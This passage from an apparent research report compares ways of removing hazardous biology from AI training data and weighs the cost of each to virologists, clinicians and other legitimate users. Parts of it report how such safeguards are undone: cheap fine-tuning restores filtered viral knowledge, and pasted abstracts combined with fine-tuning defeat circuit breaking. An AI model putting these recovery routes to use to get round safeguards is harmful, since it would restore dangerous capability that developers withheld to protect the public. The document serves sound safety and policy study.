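The team then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed almost as well as filtering on all the measures. It used the same training compute as one ordinary model, while filtering needed five runs to produce five versions. GRAM added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers it modified. Several modules could be used together without interfering with one another, so four modules allow 16 combinations.

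GRAM depended less on accurate labels than filtering did. When only half of the training data was labelled, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled half as harmless, so the model learned the hazardous subjects from it.

A simpler method did nearly as well when all the labels were correct. It trains a core model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each hazardous subject. A developer who already filters data could adopt it without redesigning the model. But the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active, and with half the labels missing, the method did no better than filtering.

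The evidence from larger models is limited because the team trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once. GRAM's result on retained virology at 5 billion parameters was also out of line with the rest, which they attribute to poorly chosen settings. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their attack fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million.

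### The three units compared

| | Whole documents | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision needed | High, because every mistake costs a whole document and even a correct decision discards harmless text | High for each token, but a mistake costs only a few words | Lower, because the reserved parameters absorb much of the hazardous text that labels miss |
| Retain cost | Between 0% and about 9% of above-chance MMLU accuracy in O'Brien and colleagues' models | A slight drop in biology, and less than document filtering at equal forgetting | 5–6% of training compute on general subjects in Shilov and colleagues; close to filtering in Roland and colleagues |
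| Overhead | Under 1% of training compute for the filter, and a full training run for each further version | A small fraction of training compute for the classifier, and a full training run for each further version | One run for all versions, with up to 10% more active parameters in the modified layers and a more complex training system |
| Largest model tested | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters | 5 billion parameters |

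A developer who can label tokens well and plans to release a single open-weight model has good reason to prefer token filtering. The model never trains to predict the hazardous text, so the developer doesn't have to trust that deleting some parameters removed all the hazardous knowledge. Localisation makes more sense when labels are poor or when the developer also wants a version that keeps the knowledge, perhaps for vetted users.

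Nobody in these projects compared token filtering with localisation on the same corpus, so it is still unknown which method better protects knowledge of ordinary biology. The two could also be combined, because gradient routing accepts labels for single tokens, although Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both labelled whole documents. With token labels, the hazardous paragraph in the textbook chapter would train only the reserved parameters, and the rest would train the whole model.

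## Evidence from models trained on protein and genome sequences

A text filter depends on someone's judgement of what each document is about, and misjudged documents cause some of the loss in utility. Filtering the training data of biological sequence models largely avoids this problem, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can use these labels to remove sequences from all viruses, or only from those that infect people. Protein language models train on proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to fill in hidden letters. Genome models learn to predict DNA in much the same way.

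Virologists use predictions from protein and genome models, although these models do not answer questions in words. The University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* reports that the protein model ESM-2, given a single sequence from the virus that causes COVID-19 and a reference sequence, identified where mutations were likely to accumulate in the spike protein. ESM-2 could do this because it had trained on sequences from related viruses, which a filter would remove.

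### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2, a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) but kept viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

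This shows that Evo 2 learned little about those viruses, but not how much the exclusion contributed. Aaron Maiwald and colleagues point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well it would have done without filtering. It might still have done poorly. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* (2026) found that predictions based on ESM-2, which had no such exclusion, were systematically worse across 41 viral datasets than across 33 cellular ones.

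The developers of ESM3, another protein model, did train an unfiltered version for comparison. To prepare ESM3-open, the public version with 1.4 billion parameters, they removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled either viral proteins or proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025, supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*). They also removed 14% of the keywords that users can enter to describe a protein's function.

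| Test | Unfiltered | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins (rank correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins (score from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Rank correlation measures how well the model's ordering of mutations, from most to least damaging, matches the ordering found in the laboratory, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relationship. A simple table of common amino acid substitutions also achieves a correlation of about 0.17, so the developers conclude that ESM3-open has essentially no information about how the tested viral families evolved.

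The model still predicted the structure of viral proteins nearly as well as before. Proteins from all organisms fold under the same physical laws, so a model can presumably learn much of what it needs from non-viral proteins. A filter based on taxonomy can therefore remove one kind of knowledge about viruses and leave another almost intact.

### Varying the size of the model and the exclusion

Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations published a much more detailed experiment in October 2026. They trained 23 models with the ESM-2 design, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a database of about 50 million protein sequences, and gave each the same length of training. At each size, they trained one model on the full database and the others on versions with progressively wider exclusions. At 3 billion parameters, they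 used only the two widest exclusions because of the expense.

The team tested how well the models could predict hidden amino acids, rank the effects of mutations, and identify pairs of amino acids that lie far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds. They measured errors on hidden amino acids in nats, a logarithmic unit in which an increase of 0.01 means that the model assigns the correct amino acid about 1% less probability.

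Removing all viruses had the following effects on viral proteins:

| Parameters | Increase in prediction error (nats) | Change in rank correlation, 31 laboratory datasets | Change in contact precision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
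| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

The changes in rank correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and by 0.231 with it. Filtering therefore prevented most of the improvement from increasing model size on viral proteins, but almost none of it on non-viral proteins.

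Prediction error on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size. An equivalence test showed that the change was smaller than 0.02 nats, about a ninth of the viral loss in the largest model. This is much better evidence that the retain domain was undamaged than Anthropic's finding of "no significant drop". However, the team trained each model only once, so the test accounts for variation between proteins but not for chance differences between training runs.

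After filtering, contact prediction precision on non-viral proteins rose by 0.60 percentage points at 3 billion parameters and 0.73 at 650 million. These gains are probably weak evidence that filtering helps. At 650 million parameters, the change ranged from −0.57 to +0.73 points depending on what was excluded, which looks like ordinary variation between training runs.

### Wide and narrow exclusions

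Each exclusion removes everything that the narrower ones do. The effects on viral proteins in models with 650 million parameters show what a developer gains by removing more data.

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of database | Increase in prediction error (nats) | Loss of contact precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% | 0.102 | 0.41 |
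| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% | 0.125 | 1.70 |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% | 0.161 | 3.60 |

The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the prediction error only 1.6 times as much. On that test, a developer could get most of the effect from a very small exclusion. In contact prediction, however, the widest filter reduced precision almost nine times as much as the narrowest. Models seem to learn about contacts from a broad range of proteins, so removing a few families has little effect on this ability. A developer choosing how wide an exclusion to make therefore has to decide which ability matters.

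The widest filter also resembles an imprecise text filter, because about 1.9 million of the sequences it removed were not viral. Average performance on non-viral proteins still stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model at every model size. This is encouraging, but the average could hide a loss on the roughly 4% of non-viral sequences that resemble viral ones closely enough for the filter to remove them. If the error on those rose by 0.1 nats, the average over a random sample would rise by only 0.004. Scoring these proteins separately would show whether the filtered model is less useful to researchers who study them.

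### Where the loss fell

Removing all viruses from the training data affected knowledge of some viruses more than others. At 650 million parameters, 81.6% of the total increase in error on the viral test came from human-infecting viruses that are not on the government control lists the team used to define pathogens of concern.

| Group of viral proteins in the test | Increase in error (nats) | Share of total increase |
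|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses that infect eukaryotes | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Other viruses that infect humans | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern, except influenza A | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% |

An increase of 0.361 nats means the model gives the correct amino acid about 30% less probability. The reduction is about 7% for the pathogens of concern and under 1% for influenza A.

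Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in error, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. In the mutation results, rank correlation fell by an average of 0.342 across the six retrovirus datasets, and this was the only family for which the team could be confident of any loss. The average fall was about 0.07 across the other 25 viral datasets, compared with 0.124 across all 31.

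The unfiltered models had learned retroviruses better than any other viral family, so their performance on retroviruses could fall the most. More generally, in the two largest model sizes, filtering tended to worsen predictions more for families that the unfiltered model had predicted well.

The average increase in loss also depends on which proteins are tested. Retroviruses supplied about 18% of the viral test sequences but only 3% of the viral sequences removed from training. If the test had represented the groups of viruses in proportion to the removed data, the average increase at 650 million parameters would have been at most about 0.07 nats, compared with the reported 0.125. Loss would still have increased, but the size of the effect differs between groups of viruses.

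This looks like a poor trade-off for legitimate research. Someone studying how HIV becomes resistant to drugs would lose much more than someone studying a pathogen on the control lists, even though the lists are the best available guide to what governments consider dangerous. Gene therapy research could also suffer, because many of its vectors are modified retroviruses.

A narrower filter might avoid much of this loss. At 650 million parameters, removing some viral families had little effect on the families that remained, so a filter limited to the listed pathogens would probably leave most work on retroviruses unaffected. But it might not make the model much safer, because these models contained little information about the listed pathogens to begin with. Nobody in this project trained a model with only those pathogens excluded. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than some other protein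 models, so the trade-off could differ in a stronger model.

Virologists can also use methods that align a protein with its known relatives. *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses* (2025) compared several kinds of model on 47 viral datasets and found that these methods performed about as well as protein language models. In the ESM3 comparison, one such method outperformed even the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The drop in a filtered model's score may therefore overstate both the practical loss to specialists and the obstacle to misuse.

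### The cost of recovery

Further training on the removed data restored average performance on viral sequences at modest cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the 3-billion-parameter model could fully recover its ability to predict hidden amino acids in 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. This is less than 0.5% of the compute used in pretraining. Recovering the ability to predict mutation effects cost even less. The estimates exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable because most of the data is public.

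Recovery slightly damaged the model's knowledge of non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the error on them rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a larger change than filtering had caused. The gap that recovery closed on viral proteins was more than ten times as large as this rise.

Restoring what the filter removed costs less than $80, which undermines the filter as protection for an open-weight model but also limits the harm to legitimate users. A virology laboratory with some machine learning experience could restore what it needs for less than the cost of many laboratory reagents. The exclusion mostly affects people who lack that experience, whether their purposes are good or bad. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data needed to train them.

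### What carries over to text models

The effect probably also grows with model size in text models, since two projects have found this. Longer training may increase it too. At 650 million parameters, the viral gap under the widest filter grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 training steps to 0.147 after 150,000, while the non-viral difference stayed below 0.006. The original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000 steps. Text models in filtering experiments have also been trained for much less time than commercial ones, so the experiments may understate how much hazardous knowledge a filter removes.

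A text filter may also have the most effect on the subjects that an unfiltered model would have known best, which need not be the most dangerous ones. A fall in the WMDP-Bio score could come mainly from well-documented topics such as viral vectors, with little change in the rarer knowledge that worries biosecurity experts. Separate scores for each topic would reveal this, as separate scores for each group of viruses did here.

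The near absence of damage to the retain domain is much less likely to carry over to language models. A protein model seems to learn little about one viral family from the proteins of another, whereas Shilov and colleagues' model became worse at medicine and chemistry when they removed only biology articles. Text also has no equivalent of taxonomic labels, so text filters make more mistakes. The protein results are therefore best read as evidence that filtering can do little damage when the boundary is clear and neighbouring subjects share little.

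The effort needed to recover removed capabilities does not carry over directly from protein models to text models either. Protein sequences are free to download in a standard format, whereas expert text on a hazardous subject can be difficult and expensive to collect. It is also uncertain how this effort changes with model size, because larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, but Rathi and Radford found the opposite in text.

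ESM-2 also has fewer ways than a text model to make up for missing knowledge. It works from a single sequence, while a text model can reason from related facts or use a paper in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with biology abstracts. Filtering could therefore reduce a capable text model's usefulness to both virologists and attackers by less than these results suggest.

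## Which scientific uses lose coverage, and whether the loss can be made good

Most people each ask a model about a narrow range of subjects, so a filter that barely changes the model's average score can still make the model much worse for some users.

### Whose questions the filter affects

Virologists lose material that the developer removed on purpose, and vaccine researchers rely on much of the same literature. Gene therapy researchers are similarly affected because WMDP-Bio covers viral vectors. O'Brien and colleagues print a sample question that someone designing a gene therapy might well ask a model, about which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

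Doctors may lose more coverage than the filter's target would lead them to expect. The twelve discarded documents that the team printed include a study of gene regulation in patients with hepatitis B and a report on lung transplant rejection in mice, which doesn't mention a virus or any other infection. Two documents are weak evidence, but the team also found that the papers its filter removed were often about biomedicine, public health and virology.

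Epidemiologists and other public health staff could find the filtered model weak on COVID-19. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to label web documents for training the classifier, and instructed it to count borderline cases as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID-19.

Biosafety officers need to know which organisms are dangerous and why, and the framework in *BioTIER* would protect their access to that information. Its open set includes general questions about virology, biosafety and bioweapons, and 10 of the set's 24 themes are close to the boundary like these.

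Schoolteachers probably lose least, since the facts they need appear in thousands of documents. A university lecturer in virology stands to lose more, because O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise hazardous lectures and exams as well as papers.

### Calculating coverage loss

Coverage loss is the share of legitimate questions or tasks, weighted by their use, that a model handles worse because of the removal. To estimate it, a developer lists the tasks that each group of users brings to the model and tests both models of a pair on every task. The results then go into a weighted average:

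coverage loss = Σ (frequency × value × drop) / Σ (frequency × value)

Frequency is how often users ask the model to do the task. Value is how much a right answer matters compared with one on other tasks. The drop is the unfiltered model's success rate minus the filtered model's, or zero if the filtered model does better. Without that rule, better answers about plant anatomy could cancel out worse ones about viral genetics, even though different people ask about the two subjects.

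The following numbers are invented. Suppose virologists use a model for three kinds of task, and a right answer is worth the same in each:

| Virologists' task (invented figures) | Share of their use | Unfiltered model succeeds | Filtered model succeeds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling findings about particular viruses | 50% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Choosing and correcting laboratory methods | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
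| General cell biology | 20% | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

Virologists lose 30 percentage points of coverage (0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 5). The unfiltered model handled 71 of every 100 tasks they gave it, and the filtered model handles 41.

Now suppose the developer repeats the calculation for everyone else who uses the model:

| Group (invented figures) | Share of all use | Coverage loss | Contribution to the average |
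|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 2% | 30% | 0.6 points |
| Vaccine and gene therapy researchers | 2% | 10% | 0.2 points |
| Public health and biosafety staff | 2% | 5% | 0.1 points |
| Clinicians | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points |
| Teachers, students and all other users | 84% | 0% | 0 points |

The average loss is 1%, but a virologist who relied on that figure alone would be badly misled. Any report on a filtered model should therefore give the loss for the worst-hit group alongside the average.

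Weighting answers by their value can change the average loss a great deal. If a right answer were worth ten times as much to a virologist as to anybody else, the average loss in this example would rise from 1% to 5.4%. The virologists' loss would stay at 30%, because the higher value applies equally to all their tasks. People will disagree about such weights, so it makes sense to publish the unweighted losses as well.

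Frequencies are easier to agree on but can still mislead. The operator of a closed model can take them from usage records, subject to users' privacy. But if the model already refuses many questions about viruses, virologists will have stopped asking them, and the records will understate their needs. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no such records and would have to survey users instead.

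Counting gains as zero means that random differences between the models can only add to the measured loss, so even a harmless filter would appear to do some damage. The developer can correct for this by applying the same formula to two unfiltered models trained with different random seeds and subtracting the result. The loss in the worst-hit group also tends to be overstated, because random error affects which group ranks worst. If filtering harmed none of five groups, and each measured drop had a standard error of 2 points, the worst of the five would still show an average loss of about 2.3 points. The developer should therefore define the groups in advance and retest the worst-hit one with new questions.

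Measuring each group separately also takes many more questions. If the two models disagree on 30% of the questions, a developer needs about 750 per group to have a good chance of ruling out a 5-point loss. That is more than the high school and college biology sections of MMLU combined.

Averages have hidden losses like this. In protein models, most of the damage to viral predictions fell on retroviruses. BioTIER found a similar pattern when it tested finished models for refusals. Refusals work differently from filtering, but they also affect legitimate users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the 144 prompts that every model should answer, and its refusals clustered in the themes close to the boundary. A school biology teacher would seldom have met a refusal, but a biosafety officer would probably have met them far more often than the average implies.

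### Existing tests for each group

MMLU already has questions relevant to some of these users. Researchers have tended to leave its virology section out of retain tests, but a virologist would look there first. That section has only 166 questions, so at a 30% disagreement rate it could reliably detect only drops of about 12 points or more. The five medical sections have about 1,150 questions in total and could detect drops as small as 4 or 5 points, so they would be a reasonable first test for clinicians.

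Medical exams could also show whether a filter aimed at virology had left medicine intact. Rathi and Radford used two such exams to check that a filter had removed medicine. But the exams test what a doctor should know, which isn't the same as what doctors ask a model. A doctor may rarely need help with a textbook diagnosis but often need it with an unfamiliar infection or an unusual drug interaction.

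LAB-Bench comes closer to research work. According to *BioTIER*, it tests how useful a model is for searching the literature, understanding laboratory protocols, interpreting figures and planning the manipulation of DNA sequences. In its ProtocolQA section, the model is given a published protocol with a deliberate error added and must identify the correction that would make the procedure work. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether models can solve practical problems with dual-use laboratory methods in virology.

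These tests could reveal losses that recall tests miss, but they are too hard for today's filtered models. Even models much larger than those of O'Brien and colleagues fail most of the questions. ProtocolQA also has only 108 questions, so with a 30% disagreement rate it could reliably detect only drops of about 15 points or more.

*BioTIER*'s 144 harmless prompts were written by biologists with doctorates and cover the neglected subjects near the boundary. But the benchmark records only whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct, so a filtered model that confidently invented a reply would pass. If experts graded the replies for accuracy, the prompts could become a useful test of coverage, particularly for teachers and biosafety staff.

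### One score read as benefit and danger

Developers already use several of these tests to check models for dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) includes ProtocolQA among its tests for weapons risk. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the Virology Capabilities Test and compares three of Amazon's models.

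| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Nova Premier's ProtocolQA score was 14 points higher than its predecessor's. In its chapter on weapons risk, the 2025 report calls this "a significant advancement" in the model's ability to navigate complex laboratory workflows. That ability could help a laboratory whose experiment keeps failing, but it could also help someone trying to carry out a dangerous procedure. If a filter lowered the score again, the model would be both safer and less useful.

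The table also shows why recall tests are a poor substitute for practical ones. Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite have the same score on WMDP-Bio, a recall test, but Nova 2.0 Lite scores almost twice as high on the more practical Virology Capabilities Test. These models differ in much more than their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. But a filtered model might also match its unfiltered counterpart on a recall test and differ greatly from it in how well it helps with an experiment.

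A developer can partly separate benefit from danger by having experts rate each question before testing, once for its value to legitimate users and once for its value to someone who intends harm. A drop in accuracy on questions about routine cloning or cell culture would then count purely as a loss. The developer would report separately any drop on questions rated high on both, so readers could see how much of the claimed safety came from removing knowledge that scientists wanted.

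For Amazon's Chem-Vision test, specialists sorted 105 chemicals into dangerous, safe and contested classes, and wrote correct answers for the safe queries and criteria for refusing the dangerous ones. The 2026 report combines the results into a single accuracy figure, so readers can't tell how often the model withheld safe information. Separate scores for the three classes would show the trade-off between safety and utility directly.

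### The missing tests with working scientists

No published evaluation of a filtered language model seems to use legitimate questions that working scientists wrote for the test, or records of what they ask. The closest is probably Rathi and Radford's test with consumers' health questions. But they were trying to remove medical knowledge, so poor answers counted as success, and another language model graded the answers.

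O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters removed a significant amount of data, which may affect the models in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't capture. The largest gap in the evidence on scientific use is that nobody currently knows whether a vaccine researcher would notice these effects in a week's work.

The Nova Premier evaluation shows how such a test might work. Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, chose 120 biology prompts intended to reveal whether the model could help with weapons. Three specialists scored each response for accuracy, completeness and safety. The scoring was blind, which presumably means they did not know one another's scores or which model had written the response. The model answered 78 prompts directly, and these answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness, a difference that a multiple-choice test would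 not have shown.

Specialists would score answers from a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart, presented in random order, to questions collected from laboratories, clinics and classrooms. Completeness deserves particular attention because filtering may leave a model able to give the standard answer but unable to mention an exception that appeared in only three papers, and a specialist would probably care most about the exception.

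### Supplying the missing passage

Some of the loss is easy to repair. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biology removed from their training data nearly as well as the unfiltered model once the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

Scientists can learn only a limited amount from that test because of its design. Each of the 1,000 questions had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it, so a model could find the answer in a single short text that somebody else had already chosen. The result is valuable because it shows that filtering did not damage basic reading of technical biology, but scientific questions can rarely be answered from one supplied text.

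In ordinary use, a search program has to find the passage first. If both models search and read equally well, the gap that remains is

remaining gap = (1 − share of searches that find the right passage) × gap without a search

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the unfiltered model answers 70% of a virologist's questions from memory and the filtered model answers 40%. Both answer 90% when they have the right passage, and the search finds it 80% of the time. With search, the unfiltered model would answer 86% of the questions and the filtered model 80%, which would reduce the gap from 30 points to 6.

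The calculation assumes that the filtered model searches as well as the unfiltered one. A model trained on little material about a virus may search without the name of the relevant protein, or without the different term that veterinary journals use for the same effect. If its searches found the right passage only 60% of the time, it would succeed on 70% of questions, and the gap would be 16 points. Nobody has measured how much filtering harms a model's searches, although this could largely determine how useful search is as a remedy.

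### What a search may not restore

Specialists recall many facts without deliberately searching for them. An immunologist who reads that a vaccine failed in older patients may think at once of a similar failure with another virus, because she has read both literatures. A filtered model could retrieve either paper if asked, but it might never connect them, since the user's question does not mention the other virus. The open-book test would not detect the loss of this ability across a field, because each of its questions depends on one abstract.

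Background knowledge also helps a model judge sources. Search results may include a retracted paper, a small study that later work contradicted, or a passage about a related but different strain. A model trained on filtered data has less basis for doubting such results than one trained on the whole literature, and may simply repeat them.

ProtocolQA would be a much better test of whether search can make up for filtered training data than questions about abstracts. It gives the model a protocol that contains an error, so reading alone isn't enough. A developer could give both kinds of question to a filtered and an unfiltered model, with and without a search tool. If search helped the filtered model catch up only on the questions about abstracts, the developer would know that it had restored facts but not the judgement needed to use them.

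Looking things up seems to help people only so much in this kind of work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test even with internet access, according to Krishna and colleagues, who describe the test as difficult by design. Much of the knowledge needed to rescue a failing experiment may not be written down in any form that a search can find. If it is also absent from training data, an unfiltered model gets it by combining many partial accounts. A filter that removes most of those accounts would then do damage that a few retrieved passages can't undo.

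### A restricted store or a fuller model

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the ability to read removed material could be useful in closed models. The provider would train one filtered model for everybody and keep dual-use documents in a separate database. The model could search that database only when answering trusted users.

The alternative is to give trusted users a model that learned the material in training. This used to require a second full training run, but Roland and colleagues can produce versions with and without a subject from one run. They base the idea on the security principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access their work requires. A virologist would get the virology module but not the nuclear physics one.

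The fuller model should help specialists more, because it restores fluency as well as facts. The restricted store is easier to control, because its operator can record which documents a user consulted, withdraw one that turns out to be too dangerous and add new papers without further training. The documents also stay out of reach if someone steals the filtered model's parameters. A thief who took the fuller model would get everything it learned, with no record of what they do with it.

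*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes trusted research environments, an existing arrangement that could suit a restricted store. Approved users run their programs where the secured data is held instead of taking copies away, and only results that pass a check can leave. The proposal concerns biological data for training AI models, and would require strong identity checks and agreements that limit use to projects in the public interest. People in some of these environments already check the output by hand, and the paper suggests that they also check for dangerous sequences and protocols.

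Such checks suit a research project that lasts months, but would suit a hospital doctor much less, since she may need an answer in minutes and only once a year. Teachers and small laboratories could also find the paperwork excessive for an occasional question. Coverage for these users depends mostly on keeping the filter narrow enough that they don't need special access.

Companies have begun to vet users of their most capable systems. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have trusted access programmes. It also reports that Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for those subjects. Ordinary users therefore still get an answer, but from a less advanced model. A developer could measure this coverage loss too in the same way, by comparing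 the two models on legitimate questions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the same article that vetting can build on the procedures drug companies already have for dangerous biological material. That makes sense for drug companies, but a lone researcher at a poorly funded university, or a public health officer in a country where the provider has no staff, would find it much harder to prove they can be trusted. If access depended on belonging to a well-known institution, the average loss among virologists might look small while the loss for those in poorer countries stayed large.

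*BioTIER* proposes keeping a narrow set of topics out of training data, letting only verified scientists ask about a middle level of dual-use topics, and opening other biology to everyone. A developer would need the restricted store or fuller model only for the middle level. This arrangement depends on reliable verification, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists inconsistent customer checks among cloud providers' current weaknesses and notes that no binding verification system governs access to models.

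Refusals are an easier way to run the middle level, since an operator can switch them off for verified scientists and adjust them when they go wrong. *BioTIER* retested four models within weeks of their first evaluation and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 73.5% of the hazardous prompts correctly, up from 45.5%, while its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. A filter can't be adjusted like that after training. For a closed model, it therefore seems sensible to filter only the narrowest and most dangerous material and leave the wider dual-use topics to refusals and vetting.

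### Restoring knowledge through further training

A laboratory that runs an open-weight model can restore knowledge by training the model further on the laboratory's own documents. This should restore more fluency than a search does, because the model learns from many papers at once.

The best evidence that such repairs last comes from protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers retrained a filtered model on the viral sequences it had missed, then trained it again on laboratory measurements of mutations. In a separate test on viral proteins, the rank correlation of its predictions was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's. Retraining on the viral sequences had therefore restored both the model's old score and what it needed to learn a new task.

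The team also tried to repair the filtered model, which had 3 billion parameters, by training it only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a different collection of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The repair was only partial, because the unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead on the main test. Still, a developer could use this training to restore some of the performance that legitimate users had lost, without releasing any removed material.

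Something similar may be possible in text. In *TheBioCollection*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) assembled 52.6 billion tokens of training material on molecules, proteins, genomes and cells, about as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their annealing stage. Training an existing language model on this collection, scientific papers and some web text more than doubled its score on the project's own biology tests and barely affected its general language ability.

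This result is encouraging for users who lost coverage of harmless biology through false positives, but it doesn't test recovery from filtering. The project's team kept the training and test examples separate but built the tests to match the collection, so part of the gain probably comes from practice with the same kinds of task. They also didn't compare the result with that of a model that had never lost the knowledge. A useful next experiment would give a filtered text model the same approved biology and measure how much it regains in virology, medicine and other neighbouring subjects.

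### The same remedies in the hands of an attacker

These repairs work whatever the user's intentions, so a filtered model that can use a virology paper to help a vaccine researcher can also use it to help an attacker. Non-viral data partly restores the model's ability, which helps protein scientists but also means that an attacker could regain some of that ability without obtaining any viral data.

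Adding circuit breaking involves the same trade-off, since it hampers anyone who pastes in a paper, whether scientist or attacker. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with providing the relevant abstract, the attack succeeded against all their models, including those with circuit breaking.

Vetting can separate legitimate researchers from attackers only if the provider controls the model. An operator can refuse an attacker access to a restricted document store, but the developer of an open-weight model can't stop anyone from connecting it to a collection of papers. The only remaining option is to restrict the papers themselves, and many are already public.

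A virologist who finds a filtered language model unhelpful may be able to use a biological AI tool instead for a specialised task, which limits the loss. An attacker with enough training may be able to do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

The strongest reason to think that filtering could still favour legitimate users is that search works better for people who already know a field. A virologist can name the paper she wants, recognise a bad result and ask a better question. A novice with harmful intentions may be unable to do any of this, and a filtered model would give him less guidance on where to begin. O'Brien and colleagues make the related point that a model adds little when a person could easily have found the information by searching.

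However, the same reasoning applies to well-meaning novices. Medical students and doctors working outside their specialty also depend on the model to learn what to look up, so they may lose more than the virologist whose subject the filter removed. An experiment could test this by giving experts and novices harmless research questions, a search tool and either a filtered or an unfiltered model. If filtering slowed the novices much more than the experts, search would be a good remedy for specialists but not for students.

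## How much loss is acceptable, and who decides

Better tests would help a developer measure how much each filter reduces a model's usefulness, but someone would still have to decide how much loss to accept. A developer could choose the strongest filter that causes no significant drop on tests of harmless knowledge, set a maximum loss for each group of users in advance, or weigh the harm a filter prevents against the benefit it removes. These rules can lead to very different filters for the same model.

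### The strongest filter with no significant drop

Published practice comes closest to a rule that filtering should cause no significant loss on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues highlighted a filtering threshold at which they found no significant drop on any harmless test, though they don't propose this as a general rule and say the choice of trade-off can depend on the use case. The rule is appealing because it seems to make a model safer without making it less useful, and nobody has to put a value on either safety or science.

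Whether a drop is statistically significant depends on the number of test questions as well as the size of the drop. The figures below assume that exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of questions, and that a filter passes if the measured drop is not significant at the usual 5% level.

| Questions in the test | Smallest measured drop that counts as significant | Chance that a filter with a true loss of 5 points passes |
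|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 points | 85% |
| 450 | 5.1 points | 51% |
| 2,000 | 2.4 points | 2% |
| 20,000 | 0.8 points | practically 0% |

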